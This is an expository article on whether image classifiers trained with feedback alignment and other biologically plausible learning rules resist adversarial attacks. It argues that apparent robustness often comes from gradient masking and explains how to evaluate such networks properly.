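# Adversarial robustness of networks trained with feedback alignment and other biologically plausible learning rules

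## Learning without backpropagation's feedback weights, and how classifiers are attacked

Feedback alignment trains artificial neural networks by sending the error signal backward through fixed random weights. The standard training method, backpropagation (BP), sends that signal through the network's own weights, which brains have no known way to do. Feedback alignment is therefore called a "biologically plausible" learning rule, a label that also loosely covers PEPITA (which uses only forward passes), predictive coding and Hebbian rules. Researchers mostly study these rules to learn how brains might learn, but several papers also report that image classifiers trained with them resist adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong answer) better than classifiers trained with BP.

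A result like that may mean either that the network is hard to fool or that this attack failed where another would easily succeed. To tell which, we need to know what the learning rule computes and what the attacker computes, and the two calculations are almost the same.

### Backpropagation and weight transport

An image classifier of the usual kind is a stack of layers. Write $x$ for the image, as a list of pixel values, and set $h_0 = x$. Layer $l$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix $W_l$, adds a bias vector $b_l$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to each element:

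$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = \phi(a_l).$$

The last layer, $L$, gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss.

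For the output layer it is easy to see which way each weight should move. For a hidden layer it is harder, because its weights affect the loss only through everything downstream. Backpropagation solves this with the chain rule. Let $\delta_l$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $a_l$, called the error signal of layer $l$. At the output, $\delta_L$ comes straight from the loss. For each earlier layer,

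$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right) \odot \phi'(a_l), \qquad \Delta W_l = -\eta\,\delta_l\,h_{l-1}^{\top},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The transposed matrix $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ does the work of assigning blame: each hidden unit receives the errors of all the units it feeds, weighted by the strength of its connection to each.

One more step of the same calculation reaches the image itself:

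$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = W_1^{\top}\delta_1.$$

This is the true input gradient. For each pixel, it gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. Training doesn't use this gradient because it leaves the pixels unchanged, but attackers use it to decide how to alter them.

Backpropagation uses each weight matrix twice, once in the forward pass and once, transposed, in the backward pass. A computer can read the same memory both times, but synapses carry signals one way, so a brain would need separate feedback synapses that somehow had the same strengths as the forward ones. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) reviewed the proposed solutions in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. They noted that signals travel backward along axons orders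 of magnitude too slowly, and that neuroscientists do not believe the brain's many two-way connections between areas match strength for strength. Backpropagation has other implausible features, such as separate forward and backward computations. In *How Important Is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?*, Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2015) argued that a second network devoted to errors could handle those features but would make the weight transport problem worse, so they treated weight transport as the central problem.

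### Random and sign-matched feedback

Feedback alignment (FA) uses the equations above but replaces $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ with a random matrix $B_{l+1}$, drawn before training and then held fixed. Direct feedback alignment (DFA) instead sends the output error $\delta_L$ straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own random matrix. The hidden layers can then compute their updates in parallel, which is why DFA also interests hardware designers.

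Sign-symmetry rules, introduced by Liao and colleagues, are a compromise in which each feedback weight copies the sign of the corresponding forward weight but not its magnitude. The variants set the magnitude differently. Uniform sign-concordant feedback (uSF) gives every weight the same magnitude, fixed random-magnitude feedback (frSF) draws random magnitudes once at the start, and batchwise random-magnitude feedback (brSF) draws new ones after every update. In the table, $M$ is a matrix of random positive numbers, and the last column gives results from a benchmark discussed below.

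| Rule | Term in place of $W_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1}$ | What the feedback path knows of $W$ | ImageNet top-1 error, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | (unchanged) | everything | 30.39% |
| uSF | $\mathrm{sign}(W_{l+1}^{\top})\,\delta_{l+1}$ | signs | 34.97% |
| frSF | $(M \odot \mathrm{sign}(W_{l+1}^{\top}))\,\delta_{l+1}$, $M$ fixed | signs | 36.5% |
| brSF | $(M \odot \mathrm{sign}(W_{l+1}^{\top}))\,\delta_{l+1}$, $M$ redrawn | signs | 37.21% |
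| FA | $B_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}$ | nothing | 85.25% |
| DFA | $B_l\,\delta_L$ | nothing | 82.45% |

Sign-symmetry reduces the weight transport problem without removing it, since the feedback path still needs one bit of information about every forward weight, its sign. Liao and colleagues trained networks on 15 datasets and found that performance depended heavily on whether the feedback weights matched the forward weights in sign, and hardly at all on their magnitudes. However, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain uSF stayed at 90% error, which is chance. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity, reduced the error to 19.5%, against 16.8% for backpropagation with the same step.

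Lillicrap and colleagues studied why fully random feedback can train a network in the simplest case, a linear network with hidden activity $h = W_1 x$ and output $W_2 h$. Let $e$ be the target minus the output. Backpropagation would send $W_2^{\top}e$ to the hidden layer, while feedback alignment sends $Be$, where $B$ is a fixed random matrix. The random signal helps if it points within 90° of the correct one, so that $e^{\top}W_2 B e > 0$ on average. At the start the angle is about 90°, so the signal is useless. But the first layer's update, $\Delta W_1 = \eta\,B e x^{\top}$, makes the same input produce extra hidden activity proportional to $Be$. This activity adds a term proportional to $e e^{\top}B^{\top}$ to the second layer's update, $\Delta W_2 = \eta\,e h^{\top}$. The term's contribution to $e^{\top}W_2 B e$ is proportional to $\lVert e\rVert^2\lVert Be\rVert^2$, which is never negative.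 The forward weights $W_2$ therefore drift toward $B^{\top}$, which makes the feedback useful even though $B$ doesn't change.

Lillicrap and colleagues checked this by training the layers in turns. They adjusted only $W_1$, then only $W_2$, after which errors sent through $B$ began to train the first layer effectively. On handwritten digits, their nonlinear network had an error rate of 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021), in *Align, then memorise*, later described the same process in shallow networks as two stages, in which the weights first align with the feedback and then fit the data.

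### What random feedback costs in accuracy

The digits result does not carry over to harder tasks. The ImageNet figures in the table come from Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021), in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, who released a software library called BioTorch and used it to train the same 18-layer network, a ResNet-18, with each rule. ImageNet asks for one of 1,000 classes, and top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. The sign-symmetry rules came within about seven points of backpropagation. FA and DFA got fewer than one image in five right. (The small lead of DFA over FA means little, because the DFA network used a different optimiser, Adam, which had helped both rules on CIFAR-10.)

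These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, measured 97.4% error for FA on a ResNet-18. The angle between the random feedback and the transposed forward weights was still above 80° in most layers, so the alignment that makes FA work in small networks had barely started. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, propose that the weights stop aligning because FA's gradients explore too few directions. They compared the gradients from 100 training steps in a network with four convolutional layers. Under backpropagation, these pointed in almost 100 effectively independent directions, while under FA the number never reached 20 and ended at 12. An optimiser that spreads each update over more directions, together with batch normalisation, raised a ResNet-18's ImageNet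 accuracy to 27.4% with FA and 17.6% with DFA, compared with 68.2% for backpropagation with the same changes.

Some reported accuracies for DFA are higher, but those methods also use some backpropagation. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) divided a 32-layer ResNet into three modules, using backpropagation within each module and sending direct random feedback only to each module as a whole. This gave 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 69.2% for full backpropagation. Replacing each fixed random matrix with a small trained network raised accuracy to 61.3%. On a small vision transformer, the version with fixed random matrices reached 0.72%.

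Other variants come close to backpropagation's accuracy by learning the feedback weights too. The "weight mirror" of Akrout and colleagues reached 30.2% error on a ResNet-18, compared with 30.1% for backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) cites 68.5% accuracy for Product Feedback Alignment, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation. The weight mirror succeeds because its feedback weights come to match the transposed forward weights, to within 12° in every layer of a larger ResNet. This match is encouraging for theories of the brain but less useful for studying robustness, since a rule that computes nearly the same updates as backpropagation will presumably produce a network with nearly the same weaknesses.

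The lower accuracy of these learning rules pushes robustness experiments toward small datasets, and even there the networks differ in accuracy before any attack. The ResNet-20 networks that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout attacked on CIFAR-10 had error rates of about 30% when trained with FA and 9 or 10% with backpropagation.

### How attackers find adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. "Slightly" needs a number, and the usual one is the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can then choose any image in the set

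$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\}$$

whose pixels stay within the valid range. The common setting for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.03, which is 8 steps out of the 255 in an ordinary image file. Some of the papers on biologically plausible rules go up to 0.1 or even 0.5. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do well there, and a curve that stays high at that size is a sign that the attack is broken.

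Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy overstates how robust the model is.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute the true input gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once:

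$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right),$$

where $f$ is the classifier. If the loss were a straight slope around $x$, this would be the best possible attack: each pixel moves the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss, and the loss goes up by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Real losses curve, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

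$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\!\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\right)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. PGD is normally a much stronger attack than FGSM, so a model that resists PGD but not FGSM is suspect.

Other attacks do not need the target's gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model, often one they trained for the same task, and tries them on the target. This works because the same perturbation often fools several networks. The Square attack needs only the target's class scores. It changes the colour of randomly placed square patches, within $\varepsilon$, and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

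The Boundary attack needs even less information, only the predicted class. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and moves it step by step toward the original, keeping it misclassified. HopSkipJump takes the same approach with far fewer queries. It tests many small random changes near the decision boundary, notes which ones change the predicted class, and uses them to estimate the direction in which to move. Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) used both attacks to check their gradient-based results in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*.

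Results from a single attack can be misleading, so robustness researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the set contains two refined versions of PGD; FAB, which searches for the closest decision boundary; and Square. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their results under AutoAttack.

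The models at the top of that leaderboard owe their robustness to adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write it as a problem with two levels,

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{x'_i \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'_i), y_i),$$

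in which PGD searches for the worst image within reach of each training image and the weights $\theta$ then adjust to it. The best CIFAR-10 entry at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ reaches 75.28% robust accuracy with 93.6% clean accuracy, as Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports. Part of that comes from a step after training: *MeanSparse* (2024) started from an adversarially trained network at 73.71% and raised it by filtering out small variations in its internal features.

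Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and takes a lot of computation. Across 96 models at this setting, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a model trained on 300 million generated images to reach about 74%, and cites an estimate that reaching the expected ceiling near 90% would take roughly a billion times more computation. A learning rule that made networks robust as a by-product would be valuable, and 75% at 8/255 is the figure to compare it with.

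### Why a brain-like rule might help

The hypothesis is that networks trained with rules closer to the brain's are harder to fool than networks trained with backpropagation. It is appealing partly because most adversarial perturbations do not fool people, who often cannot even see them, and brains do not seem to learn by backpropagation. Perhaps backpropagation makes networks fragile.

This argument is weak. People differ from image classifiers in their eyes, experience and visual wiring, and any of these could explain the difference. The comparison is also uneven, because an attacker tunes a perturbation to one particular network, using its gradient or its outputs on thousands of queries, and keeps $\varepsilon$ small enough that a person will still see the same object. Nobody can compute the input gradient of a human brain, so nobody has run the equivalent attack on a person.

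Anyone who has a trained classifier's forward weights and biases can compute the gradient $W_1^{\top}\delta_1$ with the ordinary backpropagation equations, whichever rule produced the weights. The random feedback matrices $B$ are not part of the finished classifier. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout suggest that the noisy gradients of feedback alignment could blunt white-box attacks, which depend on good gradients, and Berriche and colleagues say much the same of sign-symmetry. This argument confuses the gradient used in training with the gradient available to an attacker. An attacker who sends the error back through the $B$ matrices gets a different vector, the feedback gradient, and may well fail with it. That failure would be gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but a poor gradient does not lead to them.

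A better version of the hypothesis is that the learning rule affects robustness by leading training to different forward weights. Many settings of the weights fit the same training images, and Refinetti and colleagues found that a network trained with DFA converges to the solution whose true gradient best agrees with the random feedback. Its class boundaries could therefore differ from those of a network trained with backpropagation, and they might lie farther from the images. The alignment theory does not predict that they do, and an attack that uses the feedback gradient cannot determine whether they do.

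## Why an attack can fail on a network that is not robust

The claim that a white-box attacker can always compute the true input gradient needs an argument, because some papers on these learning rules assume otherwise.

### Why the attacker can ignore the feedback weights

Feedback alignment uses its feedback matrices only during training, to turn the output error into weight updates. If backpropagation and feedback alignment produced the same forward weights and biases, the two networks would classify every image identically and have the same adversarial examples.

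The trained network is therefore an ordinary function of its input, with a derivative almost everywhere. With ReLU, a common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, the derivative is undefined only where a unit's input is exactly zero. The derivative depends only on the function, regardless of how the weights were learned.

The last premise is that the attacker holds the forward weights, which is what "white-box" means. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that evaluations should grant this access even if real attackers rarely have it. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep small secrets, provided the defender can easily replace them and nobody can extract them by querying the system. Trained weights fail the first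 condition, since replacing them means training again.

The attacker can compute the true gradient with one forward and one backward pass. Feedback alignment could still give some robustness, since the forward weights it learns might make the network hard to fool. The argument doesn't cover systems that use random weights hidden from the attacker in the prediction itself.

The mistake is easy to make because deep learning software computes gradients by chaining together each layer's own rule for the backward pass. A library can implement feedback alignment by giving each layer a backward rule that uses $B$. An attack program that uses this library to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image will then get the feedback gradient instead of the true gradient, without any warning. Copying the forward weights into ordinary layers and attacking that copy avoids the problem.

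Anyone can also check a gradient numerically by raising one pixel slightly, running the network forward, and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the pixel. This uses no backward pass, so it gives the true slope, and a feedback gradient will usually differ from it.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a single score. A positive score means class A and a negative one class B. The weights are

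$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad s(x)=w_2^{\top}W_1x-1.4=3x_1+x_2-1.4.$$

The hidden units stay positive for every input used here, so ReLU does not change the numbers. The input $(0.5, 0.2)$ has a score of 0.3, so the network predicts class A. The attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and wants to push the score below zero.

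The true gradient of the score is $W_1^{\top}w_2 = (3,1)$. Both entries are positive, so the attacker lowers both inputs. Suppose training used the feedback vector $b=(1,2)$ in place of $w_2$, and the attacker uses it too. The attacker's gradient becomes $W_1^{\top}b = (3,-1)$. Its second entry has the wrong sign, so the attacker raises $x_2$ instead of lowering it.

| | True gradient | Feedback gradient |
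|---|---|---|
| Vector sent back from the score | $(2,1)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| Gradient at the input | $(3,1)$ | $(3,-1)$ |
| Altered input at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $(0.4,\,0.1)$ | $(0.4,\,0.3)$ |
| Score after the attack | $-0.1$ (class B) | $0.1$ (still class A) |
| Smallest $\varepsilon$ that flips the class | 0.075 | 0.15 |

The network is the same in both columns, but someone who measured its robustness with the feedback gradient would conclude that fooling it takes twice as large a change as it actually does. PGD would not help, because the score is linear. The feedback gradient is therefore the same at every step, and repeated small steps end at the same point as one large step.

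The feedback vector is fairly well aligned by the standards of feedback alignment. The cosine of its angle with $w_2$ is $4/5$, so the angle is about 37°, whereas Akrout and colleagues measured 80° or more in most layers of a ResNet-18. Training can work with any angle below 90° because it makes many thousands of small updates and the alignment improves along the way. An attacker has neither advantage, since the weights no longer change and the attacker can change each pixel only by a small fixed amount. Half of this perturbation budget is wasted if the sign is wrong on pixels that matter.

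The cost of wrong signs is easy to write down. If the score has true gradient $g$ and the attacker steps against the signs of some other vector $v$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = -\varepsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i) = -\varepsilon\left(\sum_{\text{signs agree}}|g_i| \;-\sum_{\text{signs differ}}|g_i|\right).$$

An attack that uses the true gradient gets every sign right and lowers the score as much as possible. If the signs are random, the effects of the right and wrong signs nearly cancel. When all $d$ entries of $g$ have about the same size, random signs typically move the score only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as far as the true gradient would. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this is about 1/55 as far. Random noise at $\varepsilon=0.1$ would then shift the score about as much as a true-gradient attack at $\varepsilon=0.0018$, which is less than half of one step on the 255-step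 pixel scale.

Sign-symmetric feedback falls between these cases. In the example, the feedback vector would be $(1,1)$, which is 18° from $w_2$. The gradient at the input would then be $(2,0)$, so an attack using it would lower only $x_1$ and bring the score to exactly zero, the boundary between the classes.

The example uses the real $W_1$ for the last step down to the input, but software that replaces every layer's backward rule will use a random matrix $B_1$ there too. Training doesn't need $B_1$, because there are no weights below the first layer to update, so nothing in training aligns $W_1$ with it. In a fully connected network, the feedback gradient at the image then has almost no relation to the true gradient, however well the upper layers have aligned. An attack that uses it should do little better than random noise.

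### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Researchers studying attacks encountered gradient masking long before anyone attacked a feedback-alignment network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines the term broadly to cover any defence that works by making the gradient useless, whether the gradient is too small, too noisy or "pointed in the wrong direction", even if the defender did not intend this.

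Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable and found three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of numerical error or a step in the defence that has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness at prediction time, which makes any single gradient a poor estimate of the average. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running the input through a network many times.

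A feedback gradient is most like a shattered gradient, because it is incorrect. In the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, the system under attack caused the error. A feedback-alignment network has a usable gradient, but the attacker calculates it incorrectly, which is much easier to fix.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD.
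- An attack without access to the gradient beats one with full access. The white-box attacker could have run the weaker attack too.
- An attack with no limit on $\varepsilon$ fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker can simply swap the image for one of another class.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more inside the allowed range, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
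- Raising $\varepsilon$ does not raise the success rate.

For feedback gradients, the clearest of these signs is accuracy that stays flat as $\varepsilon$ grows. Comparing FGSM with PGD may reveal nothing, because both follow the same wrong direction and fail. Carlini and colleagues note that changes of 0.2 already make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, whereas people can often still read a handwritten digit at 0.3, so the point at which accuracy should collapse depends on the dataset. By 0.5, it must have fallen to chance on any dataset. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019) reported accuracy of about 97% on digits for feedback alignment up to $\varepsilon=1$, where an attacker could replace each digit with any other.

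A more direct check is to replace the suspect gradient with random noise and run the attack again. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this check to a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. The attack did about as well with noise as with the gradient, so the gradient had contributed almost nothing and the defence's apparent robustness came from masking. The check would take minutes on a feedback-alignment network.

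### Getting past a masked gradient

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose that one layer of the network, $f^i$, has no useful derivative. The attacker picks a smooth function $q$ that gives nearly the same outputs. The forward pass uses the real $f^i$, so the prediction and the loss are exact, and only the backward pass uses the derivative of $q$. A common case is a filter $t$ that cleans up the image before classification. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, $t(x)\approx x$, the attacker can treat the filter as if it did nothing on the way back:

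$$\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{\,u=t(x)}.$$

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacks randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. For vanishing or exploding gradients, it rewrites the problem in different variables to remove the long computation that causes them.

BPDA resembles feedback alignment in that both run the network forward exactly and then send the error back through a substitute. BPDA can still find adversarial examples because the attacker chooses a substitute that approximates the real layer, and the small errors mostly average out over many steps. Athalye and colleagues report that it often needs more steps than an attack using the exact gradient. Random feedback matrices do not approximate the forward weights at the start of training and may align with them only slightly by the end. An inexact gradient can still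 be useful, however, and any adversarial example found through the feedback weights is as valid as one found another way.

Athalye and colleagues used these methods to test nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven were tested on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.031$, and their accuracy fell to between 0 and 9%. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under the same conditions and showed none of the warning signs.

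### Saturation, which can hide even the true gradient

An attack can fail even when it computes the gradient with the forward weights, because a very confident network can have a true gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

The raw class scores of a network are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. With two classes, let $g$ be the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of the other. The other class then gets probability

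$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}} \approx e^{-g}.$$

The attacker wants to shrink $g$, so the attack depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to $g$. For cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}=-\log(1-p)$ and the derivative is $-p$, which shrinks like $e^{-g}$ as $g$ grows. For squared error on the softmax outputs, $\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\left(p^2+p^2\right)=p^2$ and the derivative is $-2p^2(1-p)$, which shrinks like $e^{-2g}$. By the chain rule, this derivative multiplies the rest of the input gradient.

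Sign-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD can work with very small gradients because they use only the sign of each component, and $10^{-30}$ has the same sign as 1. But if the whole gradient rounds to zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, stores numbers at full accuracy down to about $1.2\times10^{-38}$ and at reduced accuracy down to about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. Some hardware and software rounds everything in the reduced-accuracy range to zero, so the cut-off varies.

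| Logit gap $g$ | Cross-entropy factor | Squared-error factor | Result in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7\times10^{-3}$ | $9\times10^{-5}$ | both usable |
| 20 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | $9\times10^{-18}$ | both nonzero |
| 50 | $2\times10^{-22}$ | $7\times10^{-44}$ | squared error may be zero |
| 90 | $8\times10^{-40}$ | $1\times10^{-78}$ | squared error is zero, cross-entropy may be |
| 110 | $2\times10^{-48}$ | $6\times10^{-96}$ | both zero |

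The gradient of squared error therefore rounds to zero at a gap of about 44 to 52, and that of cross-entropy at about 87 to 103. Cross-entropy has a milder problem above a gap of about 17, where the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit disappears. The rest only raises the wrong logit, so the gradient can have the wrong sign for some pixels.

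Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found zero gradients in ordinary networks with no defence. They trained classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, an easy two-class task on which the networks became extremely confident. The gradient was zero for an image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, but nonzero for a similar-looking image with a gap of 36.6. When they ran PGD on a ResNet-20 trained only on plain bubbles, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 test bubbles.

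Under cross-entropy attacks, that ResNet-20 appeared to be 100% robust even at $\varepsilon=255/255$, where the attacker can turn any image into any other. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss based on the difference between the logits, its robust accuracy at that size fell to zero. A second ResNet-20, whose training data also included harder images, had a robust accuracy under cross-entropy that rose from 17% at 4/255 to 64% at 255/255, although a larger $\varepsilon$ can only help the attacker. The logit loss brought it to zero at every size tested. The first network still classified every image correctly at 8/255 under the logit loss. Masking therefore shows that the attack in use cannot measure a network's robustness, but it doesn't prove that the network is fragile at small $\varepsilon$.

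In 2017 Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed a defence modelled on the brain, which pushes a network's units into the flat parts of their nonlinearity. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a small network in this way, and FGSM lowered its accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%. But FGSM had left 97.9% of the images unchanged, because every entry of their gradient was exactly zero. Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoid units and tested the protected network on the resulting images. Its accuracy fell to 1.7%, slightly below the 2.5% of an unprotected network. They did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's networks.

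Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that saturation can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 keeps the largest logit the largest, so the predictions and the set of adversarial examples stay the same. But the gaps between logits become 1,000 times larger, and cross-entropy attacks may stop working. Croce and Hein tested the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, measured 79.1% robust accuracy for that defence with cross-entropy and 40.1% with a rescaled loss.

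Their loss divides the logits by the current gap and multiplies them by a factor recalculated at every step to minimise rounding error. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at $\varepsilon=8/255$, all built to be robust, this loss lowered the measured accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with cross-entropy. Severe saturation is thus uncommon among well-known defences, but attacks that use cross-entropy normally overestimate robust accuracy slightly.

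A simpler remedy is to attack the logits directly. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) reports that attackers used this method to get past defensive distillation, an early defence that saturated the softmax. Double precision also helps because it raises the cut-off for cross-entropy to a logit gap of about 744.

Saturation matters here because biologically plausible rules can produce logits of very different sizes. When Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained a ResNet-56 with DFA and plain gradient descent, the forward weights in its first layers grew far larger than the feedback weights. Large weights make large logit gaps more likely but do not guarantee them. Even if a study uses the true gradient for every network, its ranking of the learning rules could therefore reflect the networks' confidence rather than their robustness, unless it also reports the gaps or uses a loss that does not depend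 on them.

### AutoAttack and attacks made for one defence

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would no longer have to tune attacks by hand. Its version of PGD sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image found so far. One run uses cross-entropy. Another uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

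$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom equally and leaves the ratio as it was, so saturation of the softmax cannot hide anything from this loss. It needs at least three classes, which is why Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator for their ballots. AutoAttack then adds FAB and a run of Square with 5,000 queries.

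Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 points. They recommend the set as a minimum test for new defences.

AutoAttack does not solve the problem of feedback gradients. Both versions of PGD, as well as FAB, use the gradient that the software returns. If that is the feedback gradient, all three fail, and the result depends entirely on the 5,000 queries of Square. Someone who runs AutoAttack on a feedback-alignment network without first replacing the backward rules could therefore report a high robust accuracy that is only weak evidence of robustness.

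Weak attacks have made other defences look robust too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated them all using only known techniques. Nearly all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. But many of their tests had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence, or had maximised a loss that did not track misclassification, so even a perfect search would have missed adversarial examples. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and that the best ones tend to be simpler than those the inventors had tried. For feedback alignment, the adaptive attack is simply ordinary PGD through the forward weights.

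By contrast, one of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients through the trained network's own function, so copying the weights elsewhere would not remove the masking. It keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch many units on or off and make the output jump. Its inventors intended it to destroy useful gradient information. Tramèr and colleagues suggest gradient-free attacks for losses like this that are hard to differentiate.

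Newer work tries to detect masking automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model before the full evaluation, using the difference between white-box and black-box results and two other measures. It reports that the screen detects masking in 92% of the configurations it flags, and that the three measures together outperform any one of them. Comparing white-box and black-box results would suit feedback gradients well, because they affect only the white-box results. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cautions that measured robustness still depends heavily on an attack's settings and implementation, so a paper that names its attack only as "PGD" leaves out details that affect the result.

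### What transfer and gradient-free attacks can show

If a network misclassifies an altered image within $\varepsilon$ of the original, it is not robust on that image, no matter how the attacker found the alteration. A failed attack proves only that this attack found no such image, so the fairest measure counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count over a separate average for each attack. A mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness, but they note that the computation is often too large, even for networks of modest size, when the network was not designed with such proofs in mind.

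Transfer attacks are useful against gradient masking because the attacker computes the gradient on a different model, where it is effective. If a feedback-alignment network resists attacks that use its own feedback gradient but misclassifies adversarial images made on a backpropagation network, it only appeared robust.

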